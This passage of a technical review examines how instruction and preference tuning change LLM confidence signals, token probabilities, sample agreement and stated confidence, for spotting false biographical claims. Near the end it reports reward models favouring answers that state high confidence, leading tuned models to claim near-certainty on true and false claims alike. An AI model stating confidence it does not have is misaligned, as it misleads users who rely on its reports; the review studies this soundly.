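| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

CCP led on all four models, though the margins of error were mostly between 0.03 and 0.05. It also led on biographies in Chinese, Arabic and Russian, where people had labeled the claims. On 100 English claims with human labels, all from Vicuna, CCP scored 0.78 and the plain product 0.67. FActScore, which has access to Wikipedia, scored 0.72 on those claims. But 100 claims is a small sample, and the checker agreed with the annotators 77.2% of the time, so many of the labels used to compute the table's scores are probably wrong.

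Without a base version of GPT-3.5-turbo, nobody can tell whether tuning, greater knowledge or the choice of famous people lowered its scores. OpenAI's interface also revealed only five alternatives per token, but in a separate test this limit lowered CCP's score by only about 0.02, and it doesn't affect the plain product, which uses no alternatives. All the signals ranked claims worse as later sentences were added to the test, perhaps because biographies open with well-known facts and move on to harder ones.

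Multiplying word scores works for short claims but fails for long answers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) applied CCP to whole answers to science and mathematics questions, with mean lengths from 286 to 2,403 tokens across datasets. The scores sank toward zero for right and wrong answers alike. Even 500 factors of 0.99 multiply to only 0.007. A single mistaken contradiction label from the NLI model can also ruin the score of an otherwise sound answer.

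### The probabilities of answer letters

The best-known evidence on how tuning affects token probabilities is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI ran GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a test with four-option questions from 57 subjects, and plotted the probability the model assigned to each answer letter against how often that letter was correct. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but its calibration on the same questions was significantly worse after post-training. The comparison covers only one model and does not separate the stages of post-training.

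Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on MMLU with six open models, a small and a large version each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. To test whether the fault lay with the chat template, the markup that separates the user's text from the assistant's, they ran each tuned model both with the template and without it, using the base model's prompt.

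Average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models without the template and 0.220 with it. Most of this increase in calibration error remains when the tuned models get the same prompt as the base models. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with tuning and by another 1.1 with the template, even though calibration worsened.

Calibration worsened much more in some models than in others. ECE rose from 0.057 to 0.109 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but from 0.062 to 0.421 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. With the template, the Gemma model answered 58.1% of the questions correctly, so its ECE would have been 0.419 if it had assigned 100% confidence to every answer. Its actual ECE was almost the same, which suggests that it assigned nearly full confidence to almost every answer, including the 42% it got wrong.

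Müller and colleagues examined the distribution of the scores as well as their average error. They selected base, instruct and reasoning models from OpenAI, Mistral, Meta, Qwen and Google. The four multiple-choice sets were MMLU, which they used to test factual recall, ARC-Challenge (science), GSM8K-MC (school mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Each prompt included three solved examples and asked for a single letter. They allowed only valid letters and rescaled their probabilities to sum to one.

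Instruction tuning raised ECE in most model families because, as the plots show, many of the instruct models placed nearly all their probability on one letter, question after question. This pattern is called polarization. A polarized score hardly varies between easy and hard questions, so a program can't use it to decide which answers to check. The Mistral models were an exception. Reasoning models from some providers were polarized, while those from others were not.

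Müller and colleagues could compare base models with tuned ones only for Mistral, Meta and Qwen. OpenAI's open models came without a base version, and Google's base model put so little probability on the answer letters that they had to exclude it. Some pairs also mix releases, such as the Llama 3.1 base model and the Llama 3.3 instruct model. The providers don't disclose their full training recipes, so the study can't explain why tuning spared the Mistral models. As with other released instruct models, nobody can trace the result to a single stage of tuning.

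### How a collapsed score can earn a low ECE

If a model gives its chosen letter a probability of 0.99 on every question, all the questions fall in one bin and ECE is the gap between 0.99 and the model's accuracy. ECE is then 0.02 on an easy test where the model is right 97% of the time, which looks excellent, but 0.39 on a hard test where it is right 60% of the time. AUROC is 0.5 on both tests because every answer has the same confidence.

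A model with more informative scores can have a higher expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a model's scores range from 0.4 to 0.95 and are all 5 percentage points too high. Its ECE is 0.05, more than twice that of the collapsed model on the easy test, but a program could still use its scores to find the doubtful answers.

For polarized models, ECE mostly measures how often the model is wrong. Müller and colleagues found higher ECE on the mathematics and graduate-level questions than on MMLU, and took this as a sign that token probabilities become unreliable when a task requires reasoning. Among the polarized models, lower accuracy alone would produce the same pattern. ECE also depends on which answer letters a study counts. Counting all four letters instead of only the chosen one halves the ECE of a completely polarized model, because three quarters of the scores are then near zero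 and most of those letters are wrong. Müller and colleagues pair each ECE with a calibration plot for such reasons.

The plots can't show whether a polarized model still ranks right answers above wrong ones, because sharpened scores can keep their order even when they look identical. In the previous section's reward example, with β at 0.1 instead of 0.5, the leading answers that start at 60% and 90% end at 99.997% and 99.9995%, which both look like 100% in a plot. Müller and colleagues argue that a polarized model can no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so later rescaling can't help. Testing that claim requires AUROC on unrounded scores. They list AUROC values for completeness but don't use them to judge the models.

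### Names and dates inside biographies

Token probabilities in ordinary text are affected by doubt about wording and order, which letter probabilities leave out. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tested token scores on this harder material in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* Their dataset, HalluEntity, contains 157 of the ChatGPT biographies from FActScore, split into 18,785 "entities" averaging 1.63 words. An entity can be a date, a place or a phrase such as "strategic thinking". Neutral words such as "he" or "on" are also entities, and always count as correct. About 15% of the entities are false.

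The researchers fed these biographies to 17 open models and recorded the probability each model gave to ChatGPT's words. They then averaged several token scores over each entity. Precision is the share of flagged entities that are false, and recall is the share of false entities that are flagged, both at the threshold that best balances the two. The results for Llama 3 8B are below.

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
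|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Negative log-probability, entropy and CCP over-predict errors. CCP flags every entity as false, which gives it a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.15. SAR, which weights each token by how much removing it would change the meaning of the sentence, misses about half the false entities but raises fewer false alarms.

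Focus does best. It considers only words that a language parser marks as keywords, corrects the probabilities for how common each word is, and passes uncertainty from earlier words to later ones that depend on them. Part of its lead probably comes from the keyword filter. Words such as "is" and "to" are nearly always correct in this dataset, so ignoring them helps without any knowledge of the facts. Focus also marks many correct names as doubtful, including "American" and the film title *A Bronx Tale* in one biography. An AUROC of 0.78 over all entities therefore overstates how well it separates true names from false ones.

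Plain probabilities are weak at detecting false claims partly because they depend on a word's position in the sentence. Only 9% of the first six words of a sentence were false, compared with 36% of the last six. Yet probabilities tend to be lower at the start, where many different words could come next, and higher later, where the earlier words narrow the options. In a biography of the footballer Fernandinho, the plain score rated "Fernandinho began" as more doubtful than the false detail "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" at the end. A token's probability depends on the preceding text, including any errors, and the text had already falsely mentioned a Ukrainian club, which made the name of one more probable.

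The choice of model affected AUROC much less than the choice of score. Across all 17 models, the AUROC of the plain log-probability stayed between 0.54 and 0.62, and that of Focus between 0.74 and 0.79. But none of the models wrote the biographies. Fadeeva and colleagues had warned against scoring text with a model that didn't write it, because the scores may reflect differences between the text and what the scoring model would have written. Those differences, the smaller unit, and the use of averages instead of products may help explain why CCP did worse here than in their own tests. None of the listed model names includes "instruct" or "chat", so HalluEntity doesn't test tuning either.

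### Long answers with exact labels

Errors in the labels can make a good confidence signal look weak. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid this problem with SALT, a benchmark in which every task has exactly one correct long answer. A program generates each task along with its solution, so no person or language model has to judge the answers. The main results cover six tasks: two kinds of matrix product, the output of a Python function, deductions in first-order logic, complementary DNA sequences, and a list of all the words of one category in a passage.

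The program splits each answer into units and compares them with the solution position by position. In a matrix, a unit is one number and a line is one row. The six tasks provide more than 50,000 units, and Amit and colleagues ran the tasks on over 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Because the program compares by position, an omitted number can shift all the later ones and cause them to be marked wrong even if the model computed them correctly. Amit and colleagues found that aligning answers with the solution more flexibly changes the results on some tasks.

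Token scores ranked whole lines significantly better than single units. Among single units within the same answer, AUROC for many models was between about 0.45 and 0.7, often close to chance. Calibration differed little between units and lines. The gap in ranking may be because a line counts as wrong if it contains any wrong number. A drop in probability on a number next to the wrong one can therefore correctly lower the line's score, but misidentify which unit is wrong.

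This matters for biographies because a fact-checking program has to find the false claim among the true ones in a single text. Amit and colleagues also report AUROC pooled across answers. Their main measure of ranking is the pooled figure for lines, so their headline comparisons favor the easier setting.

Amit and colleagues also compared token scores with the confidence that models stated in words. Token scores did significantly better in both calibration and ranking. The sum of the log-probabilities ranked units best, while a score based on the highest token probability was the best calibrated by a narrow margin. A sum gives longer units lower scores, which may help on matrices if numbers with more digits are harder to compute. For biographical claims, length is less likely to indicate an error. Before comparing calibration, they mapped the token scores onto a scale from 0 to 1 using whichever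 mapping worked best, so the calibration results describe corrected scores rather than raw ones.

SALT tests computed outputs, not recalled facts. A model can work out a DNA complement from the prompt, but it can't calculate whether Ylona Garcia appeared on a television show. Amit and colleagues' comparison with other benchmarks suggests caution about applying the results to other tasks. Their ranking of confidence scores agreed fairly well with the one on AIME, a mathematics competition (rank correlation 0.68 for line-level AUROC), but only weakly with the one on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. SALT also doesn't isolate the effect of ordinary tuning, because its main paired comparison is between instruct and reasoning models. In that comparison, reasoning raised accuracy but weakened the ranking.

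### Calibration suffers more clearly than ranking

There is strong evidence that tuning harms the calibration of token probabilities for multiple-choice letters. The evidence covers several model families, and the harm remains without the chat template. The evidence that tuning makes token probabilities worse at ranking claims is much weaker. Plain token probabilities rank claims poorly in tuned models, but they also did poorly in HalluEntity, where the scoring models had no chat or instruct label. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but they give no reason to blame the poor ranking mainly on tuning. Much of it can come from uncertainty about wording and order, which also affects base models.

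The closest before-and-after comparison is the experiment by Xie and colleagues in the previous section, where only DPO lowered AUROC, and only slightly. But those scores were probabilities of labels or of "Yes", and the starting model was not a base model. For now, tuning seems mainly to harm calibration, while token probabilities seem to be a weak signal for ranking claims both before and after it. Tuning could still worsen ranking in a polarized model if its scores end up tied.

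None of these studies measures AUROC on atomic claims for both a base model and its tuned version. The two versions would write different biographies, so if the tuned model made fewer obscure claims, its AUROC might change even though its probabilities were just as informative. Each version should therefore score both its own biographies and a shared set of texts, with AUROC computed within each biography as well as over the whole set. The base, SFT and DPO versions of Mistral-7B that Nakkiran and colleagues compared would suit this test because they separate two stages of tuning. Scoring the same claims with both plain probabilities and CCP would help show whether tuning had changed the model's uncertainty about facts or only its uncertainty about wording.

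## Sampling several answers when tuning has made them alike

### When ten samples agree

Sampling signals rely on a model's answers varying where it lacks knowledge. A model that has learned a person's birth date well should repeat it in every biography it writes of that person, while a model that is guessing should produce different dates. Homogenization, the loss of variation between repeated answers to the same prompt, undermines these signals because the answers then agree even where the model is unsure.

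In the earlier example of a 70/30 split, the leading answer has a probability of 0.70 before tuning, so the chance that ten independent samples all give it is 0.70^10, or about 3%. The reward raises the leading answer's probability to 0.945, which raises that chance to 0.945^10, or about 57%. If the leading answer is right on 70% of such questions, 100 such questions would produce about 57 unanimous sets of answers, of which about 17 would be wrong. The wrong sets would have a semantic entropy of zero, just like the sets for questions the model always answers correctly.

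Such ties can worsen ranking even when tuning preserves the order of the underlying probabilities. For example, if the leading answers to two questions have probabilities of 60% and 90%, the same reward might raise these to 91.7% and 98.5%. The order is unchanged, but with ten samples per question, the chance that both sets are unanimous, and their scores tie, rises from 0.2% to 36%. Taking more samples helps if the sharpening is mild. When the leading answer has a probability of 94.5%, only 6% of fifty-sample sets would be unanimous. At the 99.998% that a β of 0.1 produced in the earlier example, nearly all of them would be.

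Agreement between samples does no harm when the answer is right. How much tuning weakens agreement as a confidence signal depends on how often it makes wrong answers as uniform as right ones. Measuring the diversity of answers alone can't show how often this happens.

### Fewer plausible next tokens

To measure how far tuning narrows a model's output, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

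$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, N is the length of the output in tokens, and H is the entropy of the whole output. A model that chose evenly among four tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 4, and one that always gave the same output to the prompt would have a branching factor of 1.

Aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 typically had a branching factor two to five times lower than the base versions. "Aligned" here covers both instruction tuning and RLHF. The comparison used 50 outputs per prompt, on tasks ranging from multiple-choice reasoning to writing news and stories. At the start of the output the gap could be tenfold, for example 12 for a base model and 1.2 for an aligned one. Over five tokens, a branching factor of 12 corresponds to about 250,000 effective openings, and one of 1.2 to about 2.5.

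The branching factor usually falls further as the output grows, in both base and aligned models, because the text so far limits what can follow. Yang and colleagues raised it again by inserting unexpected text. They also lowered a base model's branching factor by giving it a short opening in the style of an aligned model. They therefore hypothesize that tuning mostly steers a model toward predictable continuations already available in the base model. If so, a different prompt may recover some of the lost variety.

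The branching factor reflects choices of wording and topic as well as fact. A model that learns to open every answer with "Sure" varies less in wording, but the facts it states may vary as much as before. Checking whether the content has become uniform requires comparing whole answers.

### How often ten answers form a single group

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, did this with 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each model answered each question ten times at temperature 1, in at most 40 tokens. A program grouped answers that were similar enough, and the single-cluster rate is the share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one group.

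| Model family | Training stage | Single-cluster rate | Mean number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Instruct | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 |
| Mistral-7B | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Mistral-7B (Zephyr) | SFT and DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu-3) | SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu-3) | SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 |

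The Qwen model lost far more variety than the others. Two other instruct models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, had rates of 5.5% and 1.0%. Liu concludes from the Zephyr results that DPO, not SFT, drives the collapse. But 1.5% and 4.0% of 200 questions are only three and eight questions, and the mean number of groups fell by about the same amount in each stage (0.65 and 0.62). In the Tulu-3 models, SFT reduced the number of groups and the later stages raised it slightly. Both recipes used a DPO penalty β of 0.1, so it can't explain why Zephyr lost more variety than Tulu-3. The preference data differed, and Tulu-3 also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Qwen's developer has not released an SFT-only model, so nobody can tell which stage caused its much larger loss.

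The rates also depend on the definition of "similar enough". Liu's main method groups two answers if their pairs of adjacent characters overlap by at least 40%. This measures spelling more than meaning, so some of the base models' nine groups are probably different wordings of one answer. When Liu instead grouped the Qwen instruct answers with NLI models, as semantic entropy normally does, only 6% to 9% of the 200 questions had a single group. On all 790 benchmark questions, the share with a single group was 40% with character pairs but 79% with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

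The rate also depends on the length limit. On 50 questions, the Qwen instruct model's rate fell from 32% with a limit of 40 tokens to 10% with 100 tokens and 8% with 200. Part of the drop occurs simply because longer texts tend to overlap less in their character pairs, but the result is still a reason not to apply the 28.5% figure to biographies.

On short answers, extra samples would probably not have helped much. Of the 790 questions, 46% had unanimous answers with three samples and 40% with ten. If a model gave its leading answer to a question 94.5% of the time, its samples would be unanimous 84% of the time with three samples and 57% with ten, which is a much steeper fall. For most of the unanimous questions, the model therefore seems to have given its leading answer more often than that. In a smaller test with five samples for each of 50 questions, raising the temperature to 1.5 still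 left 38% of questions with all their answers in one group.

### What the loss of variety does to ranking

On the 40% of questions where all ten Qwen answers formed one group, Liu reports an AUROC of 0.500 for semantic entropy. It must be 0.500 because semantic entropy is zero for all these questions and so cannot rank them. Token entropy, the average entropy of the next-token distribution over an answer, reached an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions.

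That is a weak ranking, and across all 790 questions token entropy led only narrowly:

- token entropy had an AUROC of 0.599
- a sampling score based on the similarity of embeddings had 0.588, which is not significantly lower
- semantic entropy with groups based on character pairs had 0.548

A small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, labeled the answers as correct or incorrect. It agreed with the benchmark's reference answers in 77% of 175 cases, so labeling errors may have moved all these values closer to 0.5.

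Unanimity also can't explain most of the poor ranking when NLI models group the answers. More than 90% of the 200 questions had at least two groups, but semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.51. Either the NLI models put answers with the same meaning in different groups, as Liu suspects, or the wrong answers varied about as much as the right ones.

Liu explains the advantage of token entropy by arguing that tuning destroys the variation between answers but preserves much of the uncertainty within each one. In the Zephyr models Liu measured, token entropy fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, or 66% of its base value. These results only weakly support the explanation, because semantic entropy fell less in the same models, from 2.170 to 1.897, or 87% of its base value. Semantic entropy with ten samples can't exceed 2.30, and the base model was already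 close to that limit, so the comparison is imperfect. The severe loss of variety occurred in Qwen, for which Liu gives no token entropy before and after tuning.

Liu also does not report an AUROC for the base models, so the study shows that tuning reduced variety but not that it made errors harder to find. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare AUROC before and after tuning for Llama 2 7B. They sampled 12 short answers to each of 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They represent each answer as a point, with similar answers close together, and their score measures how widely the points are spread. They call their results calibration, but the numbers are AUROC values.

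| Questions | Model | 12 samples of one wording | 6 wordings, 2 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Base | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| TriviaQA | Chat | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | Base | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Natural Questions | Chat | 0.681 | 0.731 |

With a single wording, the chat model's AUROC is lower by 0.08 on one set and 0.10 on the other. This is more direct evidence that tuning harms ranking than we have for token probabilities. But the evidence covers only one small model from 2023, and the chat version went through both instruction tuning and RLHF. The two versions also get different questions wrong, so part of the gap may come from the kinds of errors each makes.

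### Changing the wording of the prompt

The last column of the table shows the effect of asking the same question in different words. For "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", one paraphrase is "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" The chat model gained 0.04 to 0.05 from six wordings, which closed about half of its deficit, while the base model hardly changed. Both columns use 12 samples, so the gain doesn't come from extra sampling.

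Sharpening would produce this pattern if it acted on each wording separately. Suppose a base model gives answer A 55% probability under one wording and 45% under another, with the rest on answer B. A reward that favors the leading answer as strongly as in the 70/30 example moves A to 90% under the first wording and 10% under the second. Ten samples from the first wording will then be identical in 35% of cases, while sampling from both wordings will almost certainly show the disagreement.

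Cox and colleagues also measured how much of the scatter came from differences between wordings. With two wordings and six samples of each, the share would be 16.7% for a model unaffected by wording. On TriviaQA, it was 34.0% for the base model and 38.0% for the chat model. The chat model is more sensitive to wording, as the explanation requires, but the difference is modest and the base model is sensitive too.

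For GPT-3.5, wording the question differently for each of the six samples raised AUROC from 0.790 to 0.849 on TriviaQA and from 0.668 to 0.696 on Natural Questions. Paraphrasing helped more than adding irrelevant tokens or changing the system message, the general instructions that come before the question. Raising the temperature also improved AUROC, but it made the answers less accurate, which paraphrasing did not.

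All these results concern short answers. Rewording the request may have less effect on any particular fact in a longer answer, such as a biography, because the request contains little besides the person's name.

### Sampling that still works on tuned models

In their second experiment, Müller and colleagues tested four confidence signals on long reasoned answers from instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They took 250 questions from each of seven science and mathematics datasets, and each model answered every prompt ten times. For arithmetic questions, they used a follow-up prompt to extract the final number from each answer, and the score was the share of answers that gave the same number. For multiple-choice questions, the model reasoned about each option separately, and the score for each option was the share of its ten verdicts that agreed.

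Agreement between final answers was the only signal of the four that stayed well calibrated across model families and datasets, but Nakkiran and colleagues had found many instruct models overconfident on a similar score. The tasks may account for some of the difference. Ten separate chains of reasoning can diverge at any step, so they have more chances to differ than short factual answers do. The multiple-choice format also produces four verdicts per question, three of them about wrong options, and rejecting a wrong option may be easier than producing the right answer. One of Müller and colleagues' measures is the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would remain high even if every score were ten points too high.

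They name three conditions that can make the method fail: the model repeats the same mistake, the question has several valid readings, or the program groups the answers wrongly. They see no sign that any of these occurred systematically on their structured tasks, but they expect grouping to be harder for open-ended text. Their experiment included no base models and judged the signals by calibration, so it can't show how tuning affected ranking.

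Bouchard and colleagues tested confidence signals on single claims. They had five tuned models write biographies from 500 FActScore prompts and answers about 400 topics in science and geography, such as chemical elements and mountains. For each answer, they drew ten more samples and used an NLI model to estimate how strongly each sample supported each claim. A language model then checked the claims against Wikipedia. The first two columns of numbers below give the AUROC of average support. The last two give the best result from turning each claim into a question, as Farquhar and colleagues do.

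| Model | Support, biographies | Support, science and geography | Claim as question, biographies | Claim as question, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.671 | 0.654 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.669 | 0.644 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.718 | 0.623 | 0.582 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.703 | 0.618 | 0.555 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.672 | 0.634 | 0.578 |

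All five models had been tuned, yet support ranked their biographical claims far better than chance. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the claims raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies from 72% to about 90%. Sampling more than five answers brought almost no further improvement. Most of the scores were at best moderately calibrated, with ECE rarely below 0.1, so they are more useful for choosing which claims to remove than as probabilities.

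*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) found even higher values with five samples per prompt and biographies of 50 people. The AUROC of plain support ranged from 0.73 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Qwen2-VL-72B. On the five models whose token probabilities were available, support averaged 0.85 and claim-conditioned probability 0.65. Token entropy had matched or beaten the sampling scores on short answers to TruthfulQA, but the advantage of token signals that Liu describes does not extend to these biographies.

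Sampling did less well on familiar subjects in both studies. Bouchard and colleagues chose science and geography topics with especially long Wikipedia articles. Fan and colleagues also tested LongFact, a set of prompts on popular topics, where average support on the same five models fell to 0.73. Biographies mix well-known and obscure people, so some of the advantage on biographies may come from telling well-known people from obscure ones.

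### Why biographies keep more of the signal

One explanation is that a biography has room for only some of the facts a model could state, and the choice varies from sample to sample. Well-documented facts tend to appear in most samples, while a detail that the model has only weakly linked to the person may appear in one or two. Few samples then support that detail, even if all those that mention it agree.

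Bouchard and colleagues provide a partial test by comparing scores that treat omissions differently. Plain support counts an omission against the claim, another score counts only contradictions against it, and a third leaves omissions out. Plain support had the highest AUROC for all five models on both datasets. It also did best when they averaged the scores over each biography and compared the average with the biography's share of true claims. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation was 0.68 with plain support and 0.37 with absence of contradiction. Omissions evidently help indicate whether a claim is true. This favors the score of 0.35 over the score of 0.88 in the earlier example, where seven of 20 biographies listed *Maalaala Mo Kaya* and 12 didn't mention it. But an NLI model may be worse at spotting contradictions in a long text than at spotting support, which would exaggerate the difference.

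Turning a claim into a question removes the choice of which facts to include, and AUROC drops to between 0.56 and 0.65. Another cause of this drop is that a question can have several correct answers. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. A question with only one correct answer, such as "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?", already contains the claim.

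Scores that count omissions against a claim also penalize true but minor facts. A model might answer correctly when asked where someone went to school, yet leave the school out of most biographies it writes of that person.

A second explanation is that the same tuning can hide misconceptions almost completely while leaving guesses easy to detect. Many wrong answers to TruthfulQA are misconceptions that are common in the training text, so a base model may already give one of them a probability of 90%. The reward in the running example would raise this to 98.5%, and the chance that ten samples all give that answer would rise from 35% to 86%. The birth year of an obscure person is more often a guess. If the base model gives ten different years 10% each, the same reward for one wrong year raises that year's probability to only 45%, and the chance that ten samples all name it is 0.03%.

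Liu describes both patterns. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, a tuned model gave ten versions of the same correct answer, that they pass through the body harmlessly. Its answers about what Paul Revere said on his midnight ride were split between the popular misquotation "The British are coming!" and the more historical "The Regulars are coming out". This split shows that tuned models can still vary their answers where the training text conflicts. No one has cleanly tested either explanation. Doing so would require giving one model both short questions and biography prompts, before and after tuning, and sorting its errors into misconceptions and guesses.

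### The same false biography in every sample

The hardest case for sampling is a false biography that is consistent internally and across samples. Fan and colleagues show one in which a model got a historical person's profession wrong in the first sentence, then generated false details about the person's training, positions and achievements to fit that profession. Further samples were highly similar and based on the same false information, so support for these claims was high. Yet when the researchers asked the model about the person's profession in a separate session, its answers were inconsistent.

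The guess therefore varied when the model had to answer a direct question, but hardly varied at the opening of a biography. Homogenization might explain the difference, since Yang and colleagues found the greatest narrowing at the start of aligned models' output. But Fan and colleagues tested no base models, so tuning may not be the cause.

IUQ adds direct questions to ordinary sampling. The model splits each biography into claims, writes up to three questions about each claim and answers each question several times without access to the biography. IUQ then estimates how far these answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. The final score combines support from other samples with a penalty for contradictions. This penalty carries over to later claims and shrinks with distance, so a contradiction about the person's profession also counts against later claims about an invented career.

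IUQ raised the average AUROC for biographical claims from 0.833 with plain support to 0.864, and from 0.723 to 0.740 on LongFact. GPT-4o, whose direct answers contradicted its biographies least, gained only 0.016, while Gemma 3 27B, with many more contradictions, gained 0.047. In a test on four of the models, removing the carried-over penalty lowered the average for biographies only slightly, from 0.856 to 0.849.

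Direct questions ranked claims poorly on their own in the comparison by Bouchard and colleagues, but adding them helped here. One likely reason is that IUQ checks for contradictions instead of differences, and the answer "comedian" differs from the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor without contradicting it. IUQ uses about 47% more tokens than the graph-based method of Jiang and colleagues. It also uses one model to write the biography, ask the questions, answer them and judge the contradictions, and a mistake at any of these steps can go unnoticed. Fan and colleagues excluded responses where the model declined to answer, so the results don't cover people it said it knew nothing about.

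## Asking the model: verbalized confidence and self-judged truth

### Following the request and sounding sure

Asking a model how sure it is takes much less compute than sampling ten more biographies. But next-token training doesn't tie the model's stated confidence to how often it is wrong. When someone writes "I'm 90% sure" in the training text, the figure reflects that writer's knowledge, and a base model learns to reproduce such figures as text. The argument that base models should be calibrated applies to how often they give each answer, not to the confidence they state.

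Instruction tuning should make a model's stated confidence more informative, because it teaches the model to treat "give a number from 0 to 10" as a request and to use the scale described, while a base model treats the same words as text to continue. But preference tuning can make stated confidence less informative. If the human raters or the reward model give assured answers higher scores, the model learns to state high numbers for true and false claims alike.

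### Better calibration in 2023, but little better ranking

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models tuned with human feedback: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The models gave short answers to 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and all 817 questions from TruthfulQA.

Many of these systems didn't expose token probabilities, so the researchers sampled ten answers and used the share of the most common one as its probability. For stated confidence, they had the model give one, two or four guesses with a probability for each, and used the guess with the highest stated probability. The table shows the SciQ results with four guesses.

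| Model | ECE, sampled | ECE, stated | Selective accuracy, sampled | Selective accuracy, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

Selective accuracy is the accuracy on the most confident answers, averaged over every possible cutoff. Tian and colleagues abbreviate it as AUC, but it differs from AUROC because random confidence scores give the model's overall accuracy instead of 0.5. A prompt that produces more correct answers therefore raises selective accuracy even if the confidence scores are no better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

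Stated confidence with four guesses lowered ECE in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset across all three datasets, and at least halved it in eight, but it raised selective accuracy in only eight of the 15. With a single guess, GPT-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.078 to 0.024, while its selective accuracy fell from 0.950 to 0.937. The calibration gain was therefore large and fairly general, but whether ranking improved depended on the model and the questions.

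Listing alternative answers seems mainly to have lowered inflated confidence scores. On SciQ, the expected calibration error of GPT-3.5's stated confidence fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.132 with two and 0.065 with four, but its selective accuracy stayed between 0.744 and 0.766. Reasoning step by step before answering didn't help. Phrases such as "Almost certain", converted to probabilities using a survey of 123 people, worked about as well as numbers.

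Self-judged truth was a worse confidence signal for GPT-3.5 than the share of agreeing samples. P(True), estimated by repeatedly asking the model whether its answer was true, had a higher ECE and a lower selective accuracy on all three datasets.

The baseline was also weak for calibration, because homogenization inflates the share of agreeing samples. The 2023 results show that stated confidence was less inflated than this share, but not that it beat token probabilities, at least for the closed models. Newer releases don't settle the question either. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

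### Reward models that prefer a high number

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two instruction-tuned models with their preference-tuned versions, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. On multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, the instruction-tuned models' stated confidence ranged over much of the scale from 0 to 10. After preference tuning, the scores clustered near the top.

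To look for the cause, the researchers used RewardBench, a test that pairs a better and a worse answer to each prompt and checks which one a reward model scores higher. They added a line stating a random confidence level, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in this line, reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when it was the worse answer in its pair. They also scored the worse answer above the better one much more often when the worse answer had high confidence and the better one had low confidence than when neither stated a confidence level. The same bias appeared in a DPO model, whose probabilities can serve as an implicit reward.

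Such a bias can harm ranking as well as calibration. Suppose a model states either 9 or 3, choosing 9 with probability 0.7 for every true claim and 0.3 for every false one. The AUROC of the stated scores is 0.70. If the reward for stating 9 is 1 higher than for stating 3 and β is 0.5, as in the earlier examples, those probabilities rise to 0.945 and 0.76, and AUROC falls to 0.59 because most claims tie at 9. The model's probability of stating 9 would still separate true claims from false ones perfectly, but a reader who sees only the stated score can't use that probability.

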